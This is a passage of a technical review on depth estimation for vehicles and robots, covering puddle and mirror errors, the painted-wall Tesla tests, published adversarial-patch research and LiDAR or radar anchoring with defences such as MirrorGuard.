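Water reflects horizontally vibrating light more strongly, so a puddle looks different through a horizontal and a vertical polarising filter, a difference that an ordinary photograph doesn't record. Nguyen, Milford and Mahony fixed one filter to each lens of a stereo camera on a car roof. Their program fitted a plane to the road, used it to align the two images, and compared colour and brightness at each point. It also took account of the viewing angle and, in a second version, the horizontal direction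 of view relative to the car, because light from the sky is itself polarised.

On a country road, the second version found 86% of the puddle pixels, but only 38% of the pixels it marked were in labelled puddles. Without using the direction of view, it found 91%, but this precision fell to 25%. In an off-road test, precision was about 22% with or without the direction of view, because trees blocked the sky and changed the polarisation. Many false alarms were wet ground, which also polarises light, and some were small puddles that the annotators had missed. The system found around 90% of the water between 3 m and 10 m away, but off the road this fell to 20% at about 35 m.

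*A Multimodal Vision Sensor for Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses a simpler rule, which relabels a road pixel as water if its degree of polarisation is at least 0.6. If the incoming light is unpolarised, the reflection's degree of polarisation is (R_h − R_v)/(R_h + R_v). For a camera 1.5 m up, this is 0.84 at 3 m, 0.26 at 10 m and 0.09 at 30 m, so the rule would miss puddles beyond about 4.4 m. The difference R_h − R_v varies less with distance, at 13, 21 and 13 percentage points for the same three distances. Polarised skylight can strengthen or reverse this difference, depending on the sun's position.

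A depth network can also take polarisation as an input. In *Polarimetric Imaging for Perception* (2023), adding it reduced the error on driving images from 9.4% to 8.6%. That result covers driving in general, so it doesn't show whether polarisation helps at puddles.

### Replacing the pit with a flat surface

Once a program has found the water, it can replace the estimated depth with that of a level surface. On the autonomous boat described in *Solgenia* (2025), a network marks the water in one image of a stereo pair, and a program fits a plane to the corresponding 3D points with RANSAC. This works on inland water with little swell, but the fit needs enough points on the water itself, since points on a clear reflection lie below the surface. LiDAR can have the same problem. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) reports that laser points mirrored below the surface of a calm river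 distorted the fitted plane.

Lu and Chen instead use the reflection to locate the surface. They treat the reflection as a view from a virtual camera as far below the water as the real camera is above it, so the surface lies halfway between the two. This is why their error fell when they included the water. The result depends on outlining the water correctly, and with perfect outlines the error over the whole image fell further, from 12.1% to 10.2%.

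A car's program can avoid both kinds of fit by calculating distance from the camera's known height and treating the road as flat, but small tilts then cause errors that grow with distance. An uncorrected pitch of one degree shifts the horizon by about 17 pixels. Depending on the direction of the tilt, the program then places a puddle 10 m away at 9.0 m or 11.3 m, and one 30 m away at 22 m or 46 m.

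The assumption also fails in dips where water collects. If a flood's surface lies half a metre below the road under the car, a point 150 pixels below the horizon is 13.3 m away, rather than the 10 m calculated under the assumption. The water is still level, so a reliable distance to its edge would be enough to calculate its height. Even then, the corrected map shows only the water's surface, so a puddle 2 cm deep looks the same as a flooded underpass.

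## Painted walls and printed patches in driving tests

Puddles and posters mislead depth networks by accident, but people have also built scenes to mislead cars. Some use a realistic picture of a road, and others use a printed pattern that a program has adjusted to change a particular network's output. In the best-known test, shown in *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?* (2025), Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes YouTube science videos, drove a Tesla at a wall that showed a picture of the road behind it.

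### The wall in Rober's video

Rober compared a Tesla Model Y with a Lexus RX prototype. The Tesla was running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to stay attentive. The Lexus had a LiDAR sensor and was lent by the sensor's maker, Luminar.

The first tests used a child-sized mannequin. According to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot drives into Wile E Coyote fake road wall* (2025), the Tesla stopped when the mannequin stood in the road, when it moved into the road, and when bright lights shone at the car, but not in fog or heavy rain. The Lexus detected the mannequin in all conditions.

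For the last test, Rober's crew put a styrofoam wall across the full width of a road in daylight. *Tesla Autopilot Fails Wile E. Coyote Test* (Glon, 2025) describes the picture on it as blending in well with the landscape. Rober accelerated to about 40 mph, switched on Autopilot and went through the wall. *YouTuber Fools Tesla Autopilot With A Painted Wall* (George, 2025) quotes him as saying the car did so "without even a slight tap on the brakes". The Lexus stopped because laser light reflects off a wall whatever picture is on it.

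Part of the illusion persists as the car approaches the wall. Suppose a camera travels 1.5 m above a straight, level road 6 m wide. The real edges of the road reach the foot of the wall 3 m to either side of the camera's path. The painted edges start at the same two points and run to a vanishing point 1.5 m up the wall. In the image, each painted edge continues the real one in a straight line, whether the wall is 100 m or 10 m away.

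Other painted details can reveal the wall. A lane marking painted 0.75 m up the wall is halfway to the painted horizon, so the ground-contact formula puts it at twice the wall's distance. The marking seems to be 60 m away when the wall is 30 m away, and 40 m away when the wall is 20 m away. The car has driven 10 m, but the marking seems to have come 20 m closer, which is impossible for a marking on a real road. Software that compares frames and uses the car's speed could detect this mismatch with no sensor other than a camera, but a network that processes each frame separately can't.

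### What critics objected to

The video got 10 million views within two days, and Tesla supporters accused Rober of faking it. Hawkins (2025) went through the main complaints in *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird*.

One objection was that Autopilot was not on. Rober then released unedited footage, which shows that it was on a few seconds before the crash but switched off just before impact. According to NDTV, he said it disengaged 17 frames before the wall and that his feet were not on the pedals. Some of Tesla's defenders thought his hands on the steering wheel had switched it off.

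Whatever the reason for the disengagement, it came too late to explain the crash. At 40 mph the car covers 17.9 m a second. Even with hard braking of 8 m/s², it needs 17.9²/(2 × 8) = 20 m to stop. In seventeen frames it travels about 13 m if the video has 24 frames a second, and 5 m if it has 60. Autopilot was therefore still on when the car passed the last point where it could have stopped. The automatic emergency braking did not respond either, according to Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla's own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash*.

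The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had already found the same behavior in crashes into parked emergency vehicles, where Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average. Electrek calls this shady and suggests that the system detects the collision too late. Hawkins notes that NHTSA found no evidence of bad intentions, and that Tesla still counts a crash as an Autopilot crash if the system was on within the five seconds before impact.

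Critics also said that Rober should have tested Full Self-Driving (FSD) instead of Autopilot, which is older and simpler. FSD also handles city streets but, despite its name, required a supervising driver at the time. The complaint is fair about the video's title, since neither car in the video was self-driving. Hawkins says that FSD uses the same cameras, so it might have made the same mistake. The car's computer may also have been old. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla fan recreates YouTuber's Wile E. Coyote test* says that Rober's Model Y had Hardware 3 (HW3), the generation before Hardware 4 (HW4).

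Luminar had an interest in the result. It had previously run its own tests against Teslas, and it promoted the video on its website but later removed it. In the video's description, Rober thanks the company for the car and states that "no compensation was given". The crew also seems to have filmed several takes, because Autopilot comes on at 39 mph in the published video and at 42 mph in the unedited footage. The car left a hole with a cartoonish outline, which suggests the crew had cut the wall in advance and expected the car to go through.

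The failure was still real, but if Rober chose which take to publish, the video can't show how often Autopilot would fail.

### Newer hardware and software

Within two weeks, other drivers had repeated the test with FSD. Kyle Paul, a YouTuber, used a closed course and a wall supported by a truck, so he had to brake if the car didn't. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that Paul's HW3 Model Y failed on every attempt, while a Cybertruck with HW4 stopped every time. A few days later, Notebookcheck's *Model Y HW3 vs HW4 fake wall crash test* reported a comparison of two Model Ys, one with HW3 and one with HW4.

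| Test | Car | Software | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rober | Model Y, reportedly HW3 | Autopilot | Went through the wall |
| Paul | Model Y, HW3 | FSD 12.5.4.2 | Driver had to brake each time |
| Paul | Cybertruck, HW4 | FSD 13.2.8 | Stopped each time |
| Second comparison | 2022 Model Y, HW3 | Latest FSD for HW3 | Driver braked twice; on the third run the car went through |
| Second comparison | 2024 Model Y, HW4 | FSD for HW4 | Stopped each time |

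FSD did not stop the HW3 cars either, which answers the complaint about Autopilot, at least for these older cars. The HW4 results show that a car with no LiDAR can stop for a painted wall.

It is less clear why the newer cars stopped. HW4 has sharper cameras and a faster computer, and FSD 13 could process the video at full resolution. In *New 'Wile E. Coyote' Wall Video*, Singh thinks the resolution could have made the difference but says this isn't certain. Resolution could matter a great deal for a wall made of panels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1 cm joint covers one pixel at 10 m, too close to stop from 40 mph. Doubling the pixels across the same field of view would extend this to 20 m, where hard braking has to begin.

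The light also changed, because Paul tested the Cybertruck in the evening, as MotorBiscuit noted. Hagerty's *Never Stop Driving #137* mentions the objection that this could have affected the result. A picture printed to match a daytime sky may stand out against a darker one. Comparing two Model Ys at least rules out the Cybertruck's shape as the explanation, but the two cars still differed in cameras, computer and software at once.

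The small number of runs is another limitation. A car that failed to stop half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in three straight runs. Repeated runs at the same wall, on the same road and in similar light also provide little evidence of how the car would respond to other walls.

All these runs took place in March 2025. Tesla has since put driverless cars on the road, which had covered 380,000 miles by August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand*. The 2025 results may not hold for the software in those cars.

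### What a stop or a crash can show

Tesla's depth network and braking rules are not public, so a road test tests both at once. If a car hits the painted wall, the network may have output open road, or it may have output a surface that the braking software ignored. Such software must sometimes ignore apparent surfaces to avoid braking for shadows and other false alarms.

Paul told viewers that as his Model Y approached, he could see on the dashboard display that "the visualization, was not seeing the wall", as quoted by Futurism. The Cybertruck's display showed the obstacle early. This suggests that the older Model Y failed in perception rather than in braking, provided that the display shows everything the braking software uses.

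A successful stop is just as hard to interpret. The software may have detected that the painted details didn't move across the image as real objects would, or it may have detected a joint between panels, the edge of the wall or the truck holding it up. To find out which, Tesla's engineers could replay the recorded video with one of these cues removed and check the network's output at each distance. Outsiders can run Depth Anything V2 or another public network on similar video, but that would only show how that network responds.

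The tests show only whether a given car, running a given version of its software, brakes for a given wall. That is useful to the car's owner, but it doesn't measure the error of a monocular depth network. A car with several cameras and a stream of video may not depend on single-image depth.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Tesla bases its case for cameras on the fact that people drive using their eyes. According to Electrek's summary, chief executive Elon Musk argues that cameras and a neural network designed to work like a human driver will adapt to any road, so Tesla can expand faster than its competitors once the software works. Musk also objected to the cost of LiDAR, which he called "expensive and unnecessary" in 2019. Tesla later removed radar from its cars.

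In August 2025, Musk also argued on X that LiDAR and radar make cars less safe because the software has to choose which sensor to follow when they disagree, a problem he called "sensor contention". Earlier, during the move to cameras alone, he had told Electrek that very high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision, but that no such radar existed.

Waymo's robotaxis use cameras, LiDAR and radar. In an August 2026 talk reported by Carscoops, the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said "Humans of course can drive with just eyes" and called cameras a very reasonable choice for matching human performance or building an assistance product. But for cars that have to be much safer than people, he said, weak sensing gives "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

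Dolgov's answer to conflicting sensors is to process each one separately before combining the results. In one of his examples, LiDAR detected a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm when the cameras recorded almost nothing. Waymo had driven 220 million miles without a human driver by then, compared with Tesla's 380,000, but mileage alone doesn't show which choice of sensors is safer.

The painted wall is weaker evidence in this dispute than its popularity suggests. LiDAR is clearly right there and the camera's pictorial cues are wrong, but drivers almost never meet such a wall. Electrek regards the fog and rain tests as more relevant, and they fit Dolgov's argument better because bad weather removes information from the image. The wall leaves that information in place, and the HW4 cars stopped without a second kind of sensor. More sensors don't remove the problem of rare events either. Weißenberg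 (2026) writes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither Tesla's cars nor those with several kinds of sensors recognise unusual scenarios reliably.

### Patterns optimised against a network

A painted road misleads a network with cues that would also suggest depth to a person, but an adversarial patch doesn't need such cues. A program creates the patch by repeatedly adjusting a pattern's colours and checking a network's output until the pattern causes the intended error. A person may see only a colourful print or a sticker-like design and still judge the distance correctly.

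Yamanaka and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, believed they were the first to attack depth estimation with a physical patch. They optimised patterns to produce wrong depth in the area around the patch, and to keep working when the camera's position changed the pattern's size, place and perspective in the image. A printed pattern produced wrong depth in a real scene, as intended. They also mapped which parts of the image a patch could affect, since a network's estimate at one pixel depends on many other pixels.

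In 2022, Cheng and colleagues designed an inconspicuous patch to make a vehicle seem to be at the wrong distance. In field tests with a real vehicle on three routes, the patch caused a mean depth error of more than 6 m. A program that uses the depth map to find vehicles in 3D then detected the target in about 5% of video frames, down from 91%. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes an "object-oriented" patch of this kind as capable of attacks in real driving scenarios.

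Later studies tried to affect more of the object. *SAAM* (2023) aimed either to change an object's apparent distance or to hide it completely. It reports a mean depth error of almost 60%, with almost all of the target region affected. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) also optimised the patch's shape, because earlier patches had mostly affected only the area they covered. Its patches caused an average depth error of more than 7 m.

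These figures can't be ranked because the same error in metres matters more at short range. If a van 10 m away seems to be 17 m away, the relative error is 70%. At 70 m, the same 7 m error is only 10% and would still pass delta-1. A car travelling at 40 mph covers 7 m in 0.4 seconds. Losing that much braking time is enough to turn a near miss into a collision, but only if the error lasts. A pattern that works in a few frames may have no effect on a car that averages its estimates over time.

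A realistic picture, such as a painted road, may mislead many networks, because perspective and height in the frame are regularities of ordinary photographs that separately trained networks can all learn. An optimised pattern, by contrast, depends on the details of the network used to make it. It may also fool another network that has learned similar features, but this has to be tested.

Transfer to current models is also doubtful because Yamanaka and colleagues designed their patterns for convolutional networks, while most current networks build on DINOv2, a transformer. APARATE, another attack in the 2023 survey, was also designed for convolutional networks. Errors measured on older networks are therefore weak evidence about whether newer ones are vulnerable. New networks may resist old patterns and still be vulnerable to patterns optimised against the new networks.

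Recent physical tests have also included other kinds of depth sensing. The University of Florida team's driving test in September 2026 used repeating patterns to mislead stereo matching, so it gives no error figure for single-image networks.

No one has tested these patterns the way Rober tested his wall, with a production car and its own braking. Researchers usually choose a network and measure its depth map, or the output of a detector that uses the map. This tells them the size of the depth error, but not whether a car on sale would brake. The wall tests show whether the car brakes without measuring the depth error.

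### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to include such patterns in training. In adversarial training, a program searches at each step for the change to the training image that most increases the network's error, and then adjusts the network to reduce the error on the changed image. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that solve

min_θ average over images x of [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, Z) ]

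where L is the loss, Z the correct depth and δ the change to the image, within set limits. Suppose a van is 15 m away and a pattern on it makes the network output 22 m. The correct depth is still 15 m, so the network is penalised for the 7 m error and learns to give the pattern less weight. The program then searches for a new pattern that works against the adjusted network.

Training a network on attacked images to make it more resistant requires the correct depth, which isn't available for networks trained on video or stereo pairs. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues got around this by inserting an object into two views of a scene, in positions consistent with a single distance, so that the usual comparison between views could supply the training signal. They limited how many pixels an attack could change but not how much each pixel could change, because a printed patch can completely change a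 small area. The method made two networks more resistant to several attacks than the alternatives they tried, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

That benefit may not extend to a photograph of a road. A photograph on a small board can fall within the limits set for δ, but the search is unlikely to produce one because it follows the changes that raise the error fastest, and these tend to form patterns rather than coherent scenes. A wall across the whole road would exceed the limits.

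A network can't simply learn to ignore realistic pictures. Optimised patterns hardly ever occur in ordinary scenes, so a network can ignore them with little loss of accuracy. But the converging edges on Rober's wall also occur on almost every straight road, where they indicate the correct depth. A network trained to ignore them would do worse on real roads, unless it also learned to detect the wall, its borders or the wrong motion of the painted details. Nguyen and colleagues' training on street paintings comes closer to what is needed because it uses actual pictures.

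## Anchoring depth to LiDAR

LiDAR measures the distance to a poster's surface, whatever the poster shows, as it did for the painted wall, but it measures far fewer points than a camera has pixels. Anchoring therefore uses these distances to correct or guide a network's depth map, which covers the whole image.

Anchoring removes the false depth in a flat picture only if some of the LiDAR readings fall on the picture and the program gives them more weight than the camera image. At a mirror, relying on the readings can make the depth map worse, because LiDAR often measures the distance to the reflected room.

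### One scale and one shift

The simplest program fits one scale s and one shift t to the LiDAR readings in inverse depth, just as an evaluator fits them to a benchmark's true depth. It then converts every pixel with the same two numbers. A few readings are enough for the fit, and with more readings the noise largely averages out.

Suppose a program has ten readings. Nine are from ordinary surfaces in a room, where the network's inverse depths are exactly right, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 per metre. The tenth is from a poster 5 m away. The network should output 0.2 but outputs 0.02, as if the poster were 50 m away. Least squares gives s = 0.904 and t = 0.062.

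| Point | Network's output (per metre) | True distance | Distance after the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point in the room | 0.9 | 1.1 m | 1.1 m |
| Room point as far away as the poster | 0.2 | 5 m | 4.1 m |
| Farthest point in the room | 0.1 | 10 m | 6.6 m |
| Poster | 0.02 | 5 m | 12.6 m |

The fit leaves the poster at more than twice its true distance and moves a point that was correctly placed at 10 m to 6.6 m. A robust fit such as RANSAC would discard the poster's reading and give correct depths for the rest of the room, but it would leave the poster at 50 m.

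No other scale and shift would solve the problem. The network places the poster behind the 10 m point, but the poster is really in front of that point, and a positive scale can't change the order of two points. Fitting both points exactly requires a scale of −1.25, which gives every other point in the room a negative distance.

An alternative is to fit a separate scale and shift around each pixel, giving nearby readings more weight. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this with very sparse readings in *Large Depth Completion Model from Sparse Observations*. The average error was 8.8%, compared with 8.7% for a single fit per image. A local fit can in principle correct the estimated depth of a poster, but it relies on nearby readings and becomes unreliable when they are sparse or unevenly spread.

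### Readings as a prompt

Prompt Depth Anything, a 2025 network built on the Depth Anything models, takes the LiDAR readings as an extra input. It combines a low-resolution map of measured depth with the image features in the decoder, the part of the network that turns features into a depth map. This allows it to correct the depth of a poster without changing the depth of the rest of the room. The readings influence the output, but the output doesn't have to match them at any point. The network has to learn how much weight to give the readings, and if they almost always agree with the photograph in training, it gets little practice with cases like posters, where the two conflict.

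Gaps in the readings are another difficulty. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *DEPTHOR++* that Prompt Depth Anything was not trained with missing readings, so to test it they filled the gaps with a Depth Anything V2 map fitted to the available readings. With a sensor that takes only 64 readings per image, Prompt Depth Anything had an error of 9.6%, compared with 10.9% for the fitted map alone. If no reading falls on a poster, this method puts the poster's false depth into the prompt.

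### Spreading readings to nearby pixels

Depth completion fills in a dense depth map from sparse readings and a photograph. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating Sparse Depth via Depth Foundation Model for Out-of-Distribution Depth Completion*, describe a method called PSD, which starts with the single scale and shift. It uses the fitted map to give every pixel a position in 3D. For each pixel without a reading, it finds the nearest measured points in this 3D layout and calculates

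D = (1 − η)·D₀ + η·Σ Aᵢ·Sᵢ

where D₀ is a rough depth obtained by smoothing the readings across the gaps, Sᵢ are the readings at the nearest points, and η sets the balance between them. The weights Aᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for points whose image features resemble the pixel's. PSD then spreads depth between neighbouring pixels in the image, and a small trained network corrects the result.

This design should work well for a poster with LiDAR readings on it. Even if the network places part of the pictured corridor 12 m away, it places the measured points in that part of the poster at similar false distances, so they are still the nearest measured points to the pixels there. Their readings give the correct 5 m. If the poster has no readings, its pixels take their depth from readings on other surfaces. Chen and colleagues warn that errors in the network's map spread along with the readings,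 so they added the correction step.

Yu and colleagues published the Large Depth Completion Model (LDCM) in May 2026. It first calculates a coarse depth map D by minimising

Σ |∇log D − ∇log(Dᵣ + γ)|² + λ·Σ (D − S)²

The first sum, over all pixels, keeps the relative change in depth between neighboring pixels close to that in the network's map Dᵣ, after adding a constant γ to correct for the unknown shift. The second sum, over only the measured pixels, keeps the map close to the readings S. The weight λ sets the balance between the two sums. A second network takes the coarse map and the photograph and outputs a 3D position for every pixel.

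The coarse map can keep a false hole even if it matches every LiDAR reading. For example, a row of pixels might cross a hole painted on a wall 5 m away, with one reading on either side of the hole and none inside. If the network's depth goes from 5 m to 10 m and back to 5 m, it fits both readings and all the depth changes between pixels, so the map that minimizes the error keeps the whole hole. A third reading inside the hole would pull the surface forward.

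The table shows mean relative errors, in percent, from Yu and colleagues' tests. The simulated readings are imitation LiDAR scans, random points, and points at distinctive details in the image. The VOID readings come from tracking a moving camera, and the ETH3D readings come from reconstructing the scene from many photographs.

| Method | Simulated readings, average of five test sets | NYUv2, 100 or 500 points | VOID, 150 to 1,500 points | ETH3D |
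|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2, no readings | 18.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 11.4 |
| Depth Anything V2, one scale and shift | 7.1 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Prompt Depth Anything | 5.3 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| LDCM | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

LDCM is clearly the most accurate of the four, but most of its advantage comes from the second network. In a separate test, replacing the single fit with the minimisation cut the coarse map's error from 8.7% to 5.9%, but the final error only from 2.4% to 2.2%. How LDCM handles a poster therefore probably depends more on what the second network has learned than on the formula.

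Prompt Depth Anything did worse than the simple fit on ETH3D, and its results vary between studies. Chen and colleagues measured its error on VOID at 16.3%, more than three times the figure in the table. The network needs a filled-in map, so how the readings were prepared may explain part of the difference.

Chen and colleagues also compared PSD with the single scale and shift, using Depth Anything V2 for both. PSD reduced the error from 5.2% to 2.8% on VOID, and from 6.4% to 0.6% on ETH3D with readings at 1% of the pixels. On DIML, whose readings are noisy, it raised the error from 11.2% to 16.4%. They attribute this to the noise, which PSD spreads to nearby pixels. They also note that most depth networks had trained on DIML, which would have helped the single scale and shift.

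### When the readings and the photograph disagree

LiDAR readings can miss a poster entirely. If a program has 100 random readings and a poster covers 2% of the image, two will fall on the poster on average, but about 13% of the time none will. Xiang and colleagues list black surfaces among the places where small laser sensors lose the signal, so LiDAR may also record nothing in the middle of a hole painted in black.

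If there are readings on the poster, it matters how closely the program's output follows them. The averages in the table cover whole scenes and don't show this, but a test on transparent objects gives some indication. Depth cameras often measure the background behind such objects instead of their surface. In *MIR-Depth*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran PSD on images of them, and it changed none of the camera's readings by more than 1 mm, so it kept all the wrong ones. On a poster, where the readings are correct, this would be an advantage. BP-Net, another completion method, changed 21% of the readings by more than 1 mm but corrected only 0.8% of the large errors.

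### Why LiDAR measures the reflected room

LiDAR calculates distance as d = c·Δt/2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between sending a pulse and receiving it. The formula assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line to a surface and back. At a mirror, the pulse can bounce off the glass to an object and return by the same route. If the point where the pulse hits the glass is a distance a from the sensor and b from the object, then Δt = 2(a + b)/c. The measured distance is therefore a + b, as Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) explain in *Seeing is Deceiving*.

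In the earlier example of a lamp 2 m from a mirror that is 3 m away, the LiDAR records a point 5 m away in the direction it sent the pulse. The lamp's virtual image is at this point, because every point on a flat mirror is equally far from an object and its virtual image. A network that outputs the depth of the reflected room therefore matches the LiDAR measurement, so anchoring can't reveal the error.

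A pulse may also never return, for example if the mirror reflects it into the sky, leaving a gap in the LiDAR data at the mirror. Light can pass through clear glass, and Xiang and colleagues found that their sensor then recorded either nothing or the distance to something farther away.

Yahia and colleagues list wet roads among the surfaces that reflect laser light like a mirror. If the camera in the earlier puddle example were a LiDAR, a pulse aimed at the water 10 m away could reach the building and produce a point 40 m ahead and 4.5 m below the road. The water reflects roughly 40% of the light at that angle on the way out and again on the way back, so only about 16% of the light the building would normally return reaches the sensor, and the sensor may record no point. Some light also enters the water and may reflect off the asphalt beneath, giving almost the right distance if the puddle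 is shallow.

The fit that failed on the poster works much better on a mirror. Suppose the tenth reading comes from a mirror 3 m away. The network outputs the correct depth, but the LiDAR measures 5 m. The fit gives s = 1.032 and t = −0.029, which puts the mirror at 3.2 m but moves the room's farthest point from 10 m to 13.4 m. A method that keeps every LiDAR reading would put that point on the mirror at 5 m, much as the depth-completion method that Tan and colleagues tested did.

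### Phantom obstacles

False points can affect both depth maps and driving. Yahia and colleagues tested a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware close to flat mirrors. The reflections created phantom obstacles in the LiDAR data, and the vehicle braked unnecessarily. Their experiments also showed that a mirror can remove a real object from the data.

Mirrors can also affect a vehicle's estimate of its own position. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, March 2026) reported position errors of up to 6.03 m in outdoor tests with a moving mirror. The LiDAR could reject laser pulses from other devices, but this gave no protection because the mirror reflected the sensor's own pulses.

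### How MirrorGuard removes phantoms

*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, November 2026) presents a program that deletes phantom points before they reach the driving software. The program looks for large, flat, nearly vertical surfaces that might be mirrors, then finds objects that seem to lie behind them and tests those objects for three effects of reflection.

The line from the sensor to a phantom point must pass through the mirror. If m is the mirror's centre, n the direction perpendicular to its surface and p the position of the point, all measured from the sensor, the line crosses the mirror's plane at λ·p, where

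λ = (m·n)/(p·n)

The crossing must lie within the mirror's outline, and λ must be between 0 and 1, meaning the plane is nearer than the point. For the lamp's virtual image, λ = 3/5 = 0.6.

A mirror is also opaque, so LiDAR can't directly measure anything behind it. MirrorGuard therefore requires at least half of a suspected phantom's points to appear within 19 m behind an unusually bright flat surface, measured along the beam. Some laser light returns from the mirror itself, and in the recordings the mirrors were 4.4 to 13.4 times as bright as other surfaces at similar distances.

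The phantom should also be dark. If a mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, two reflections leave ρ² of it, or 64% for ρ = 0.8. The recorded phantoms were much darker, at 14% to 17% of the brightness of other surfaces at the same range. The mirror alone may not explain this. The reflected car's surface might have contributed, but a white car's phantom was just as dark.

MirrorGuard usually needs to observe an object at least four times before deleting it, which takes less than half a second at ten scans a second. It holds back only the suspicious parts of the scan and passes on about 95% of the data immediately. In simulated drives, the held points reached the driving software after 0.73 seconds. If those points included a real obstacle, a car travelling at 20 km/h would have 4.1 m less room to react.

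Bouferroum and colleagues tested the program on nine recordings from Yahia and colleagues' experiments. It removed 96.31% of the phantom vehicle's points, and 98.30% of the points it deleted came from a reflection. It wrongly deleted 483 of the 22.9 million points that did not. Processing a scan took 59 ms on average on a server processor without a graphics card, and 98.9% of scans were processed within the 100 ms between scans.

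The three tests complement one another. Used alone, the test of whether the line passes through the mirror had a precision of only 58.40%. Removing the opacity test from the full program lowered its precision to 95.6%, while removing the darkness tests reduced the share of phantom points it detected to 89.2%.

In simulated drives with a mirror and no defence, Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 runs. In five further runs with a car following, that car hit the stopped vehicle every time. With MirrorGuard, there were no stops or collisions. MirrorGuard also deleted nothing in 27 simulated drives without a reflection.

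These results are for still, flat mirrors that add an object to the scene. Bouferroum and colleagues excluded mirrors that hide objects, moving or curved mirrors, and the effects of weather and light, so MirrorDrift's moving mirror is outside the defence's scope. They also did not specifically test glass façades or wet roads, which a car encounters far more often than a roadside mirror. All the mirror recordings came from one closed site and one LiDAR model.

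MirrorGuard deletes the phantom but leaves the points on the mirror's surface, which have the correct distance. Anchoring a depth map to the filtered scan could therefore place the mirror correctly. Bouferroum and colleagues tested obstacle detection and driving, so they don't show whether this works for depth maps.

### Repairing faulty readings

MirrorGuard needs several scans, but a robot arm may have only one photograph and one depth reading per pixel. Fu and colleagues designed MIR-Depth to correct such readings on transparent objects. It takes the photograph, the sensor's depth readings, a Depth Anything V2 map and an outline of the object. Because the outline is supplied, MIR-Depth doesn't have to find the object itself.

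A first network estimates the depth of each pixel. MIR-Depth then compares candidate depths in three ranges. One is 10 cm to 2 m for every pixel, and the other two cover inverse depths within 40% and 10% of the first estimate. If that estimate is 50 cm, the narrowest range is about 45 to 56 cm. The widest range allows large corrections to the estimate, and the other two allow finer ones. MIR-Depth uses the difference between a candidate and the sensor's reading as evidence, but it can choose a depth far from the reading.

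Fu and colleagues tested MIR-Depth on 23,524 images from the dataset TransCG, half of them from the same model of LiDAR camera that Yao and colleagues used for their illusion tests. The sensors had no reading for 19% of the pixels on transparent objects, and the other readings were off by 32 mm on average. MIR-Depth reduced this error to 5.6 mm. Of the readings that were off by more than 20 mm, it brought 89.74% to within 20 mm of the true depth, compared with 88.52% for ReMake, an earlier method with the same inputs. But on four datasets that MIR-Depth had not trained on, its average errors were between 33 and 122 mm, too large for grasping a thin glass reliably.

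DEPTHOR++ deletes suspicious readings and lets a completion network fill the gaps. Xiang and colleagues designed it for the small laser sensors in phones, after finding that a missing reading does less harm than a wrong one. The program ranks the measured points by distance twice, once using the sensor's readings and once using Depth Anything V2. A point's rank is the share of points nearer than it minus the share farther away. The program then scores the disagreement as

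G = tanh(|difference between the two ranks|/0.5)

and adds a score for whether the depth differences between neighbouring points agree. If the sensor places a mirror behind most of the room but the network places it in front, the mirror's readings get high scores and the program deletes them.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on indoor photographs, taking 1,200 readings per image from the original faulty sensor data and measuring error against Tan and colleagues' dataset, which has corrected mirror depths. Deleting suspicious readings reduced the root-mean-square error on mirrors from 1.05 m to 0.60 m but raised it elsewhere from 0.13 m to 0.17 m. Xiang and colleagues think the rise may be because the dataset corrects only mirrors, so correcting any other faulty reading counts as an error. Tan and colleagues' method, Mirror3DNet, had a larger error on mirrors (0.89 m) but a slightly smaller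 one over the whole image.

The method relies on the network being right where the sensor is wrong. If both place the mirror at the depth of the reflected room, their rankings agree and the method keeps the false readings. Xiang and colleagues say the method can fail when the network's estimate is wrong.

A poster can cause the opposite error, because the readings are right and the network is wrong. In the earlier example with one poster reading out of ten, that reading has the largest disagreement in rank, 0.6 against 0.9. DEPTHOR++ would still keep it, because it deletes nothing if the correlation between the two rankings is above 0.95, and here it is 0.98. With four readings on the poster, the correlation falls to 0.92, and DEPTHOR++ can start to delete readings even though all of them are correct. By rank alone, the room's 10 m point would look the most suspicious, because the network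 places all four poster points behind it.

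## Anchoring depth to radar

Automotive radar measures distance much as LiDAR does, but with radio waves about 4 mm long instead of light. It is cheap, works in fog and darkness, and measures relative speed. But it gives few distances for a depth map, and it often can't measure how high above the road each point is.

No study appears to have tested radar anchoring on mirrors, puddles or printed scenes. The claims below about these cases are inferences from physics and from tests on ordinary streets.

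### Matching radar points to pixels

*Selection, Not Fusion* (Hou and Ohtsuki, 2026) reports that one radar sweep in the driving dataset nuScenes gives only 40 to 100 points in the front camera's view, about a thousandth as many as LiDAR. Newer radars that also measure height return more points. *Radar-Guided Polynomial Fitting for Metric Depth Estimation* (Rim, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 276 and 465 points per image for two datasets recorded with such radars.

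Older car radars have too few antennas stacked vertically to measure height well. Suppose such a radar detects a target 15 m away in a known horizontal direction, at a height anywhere from the road surface to 3 m above it. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance could belong to any of 200 pixels in one column of the image.

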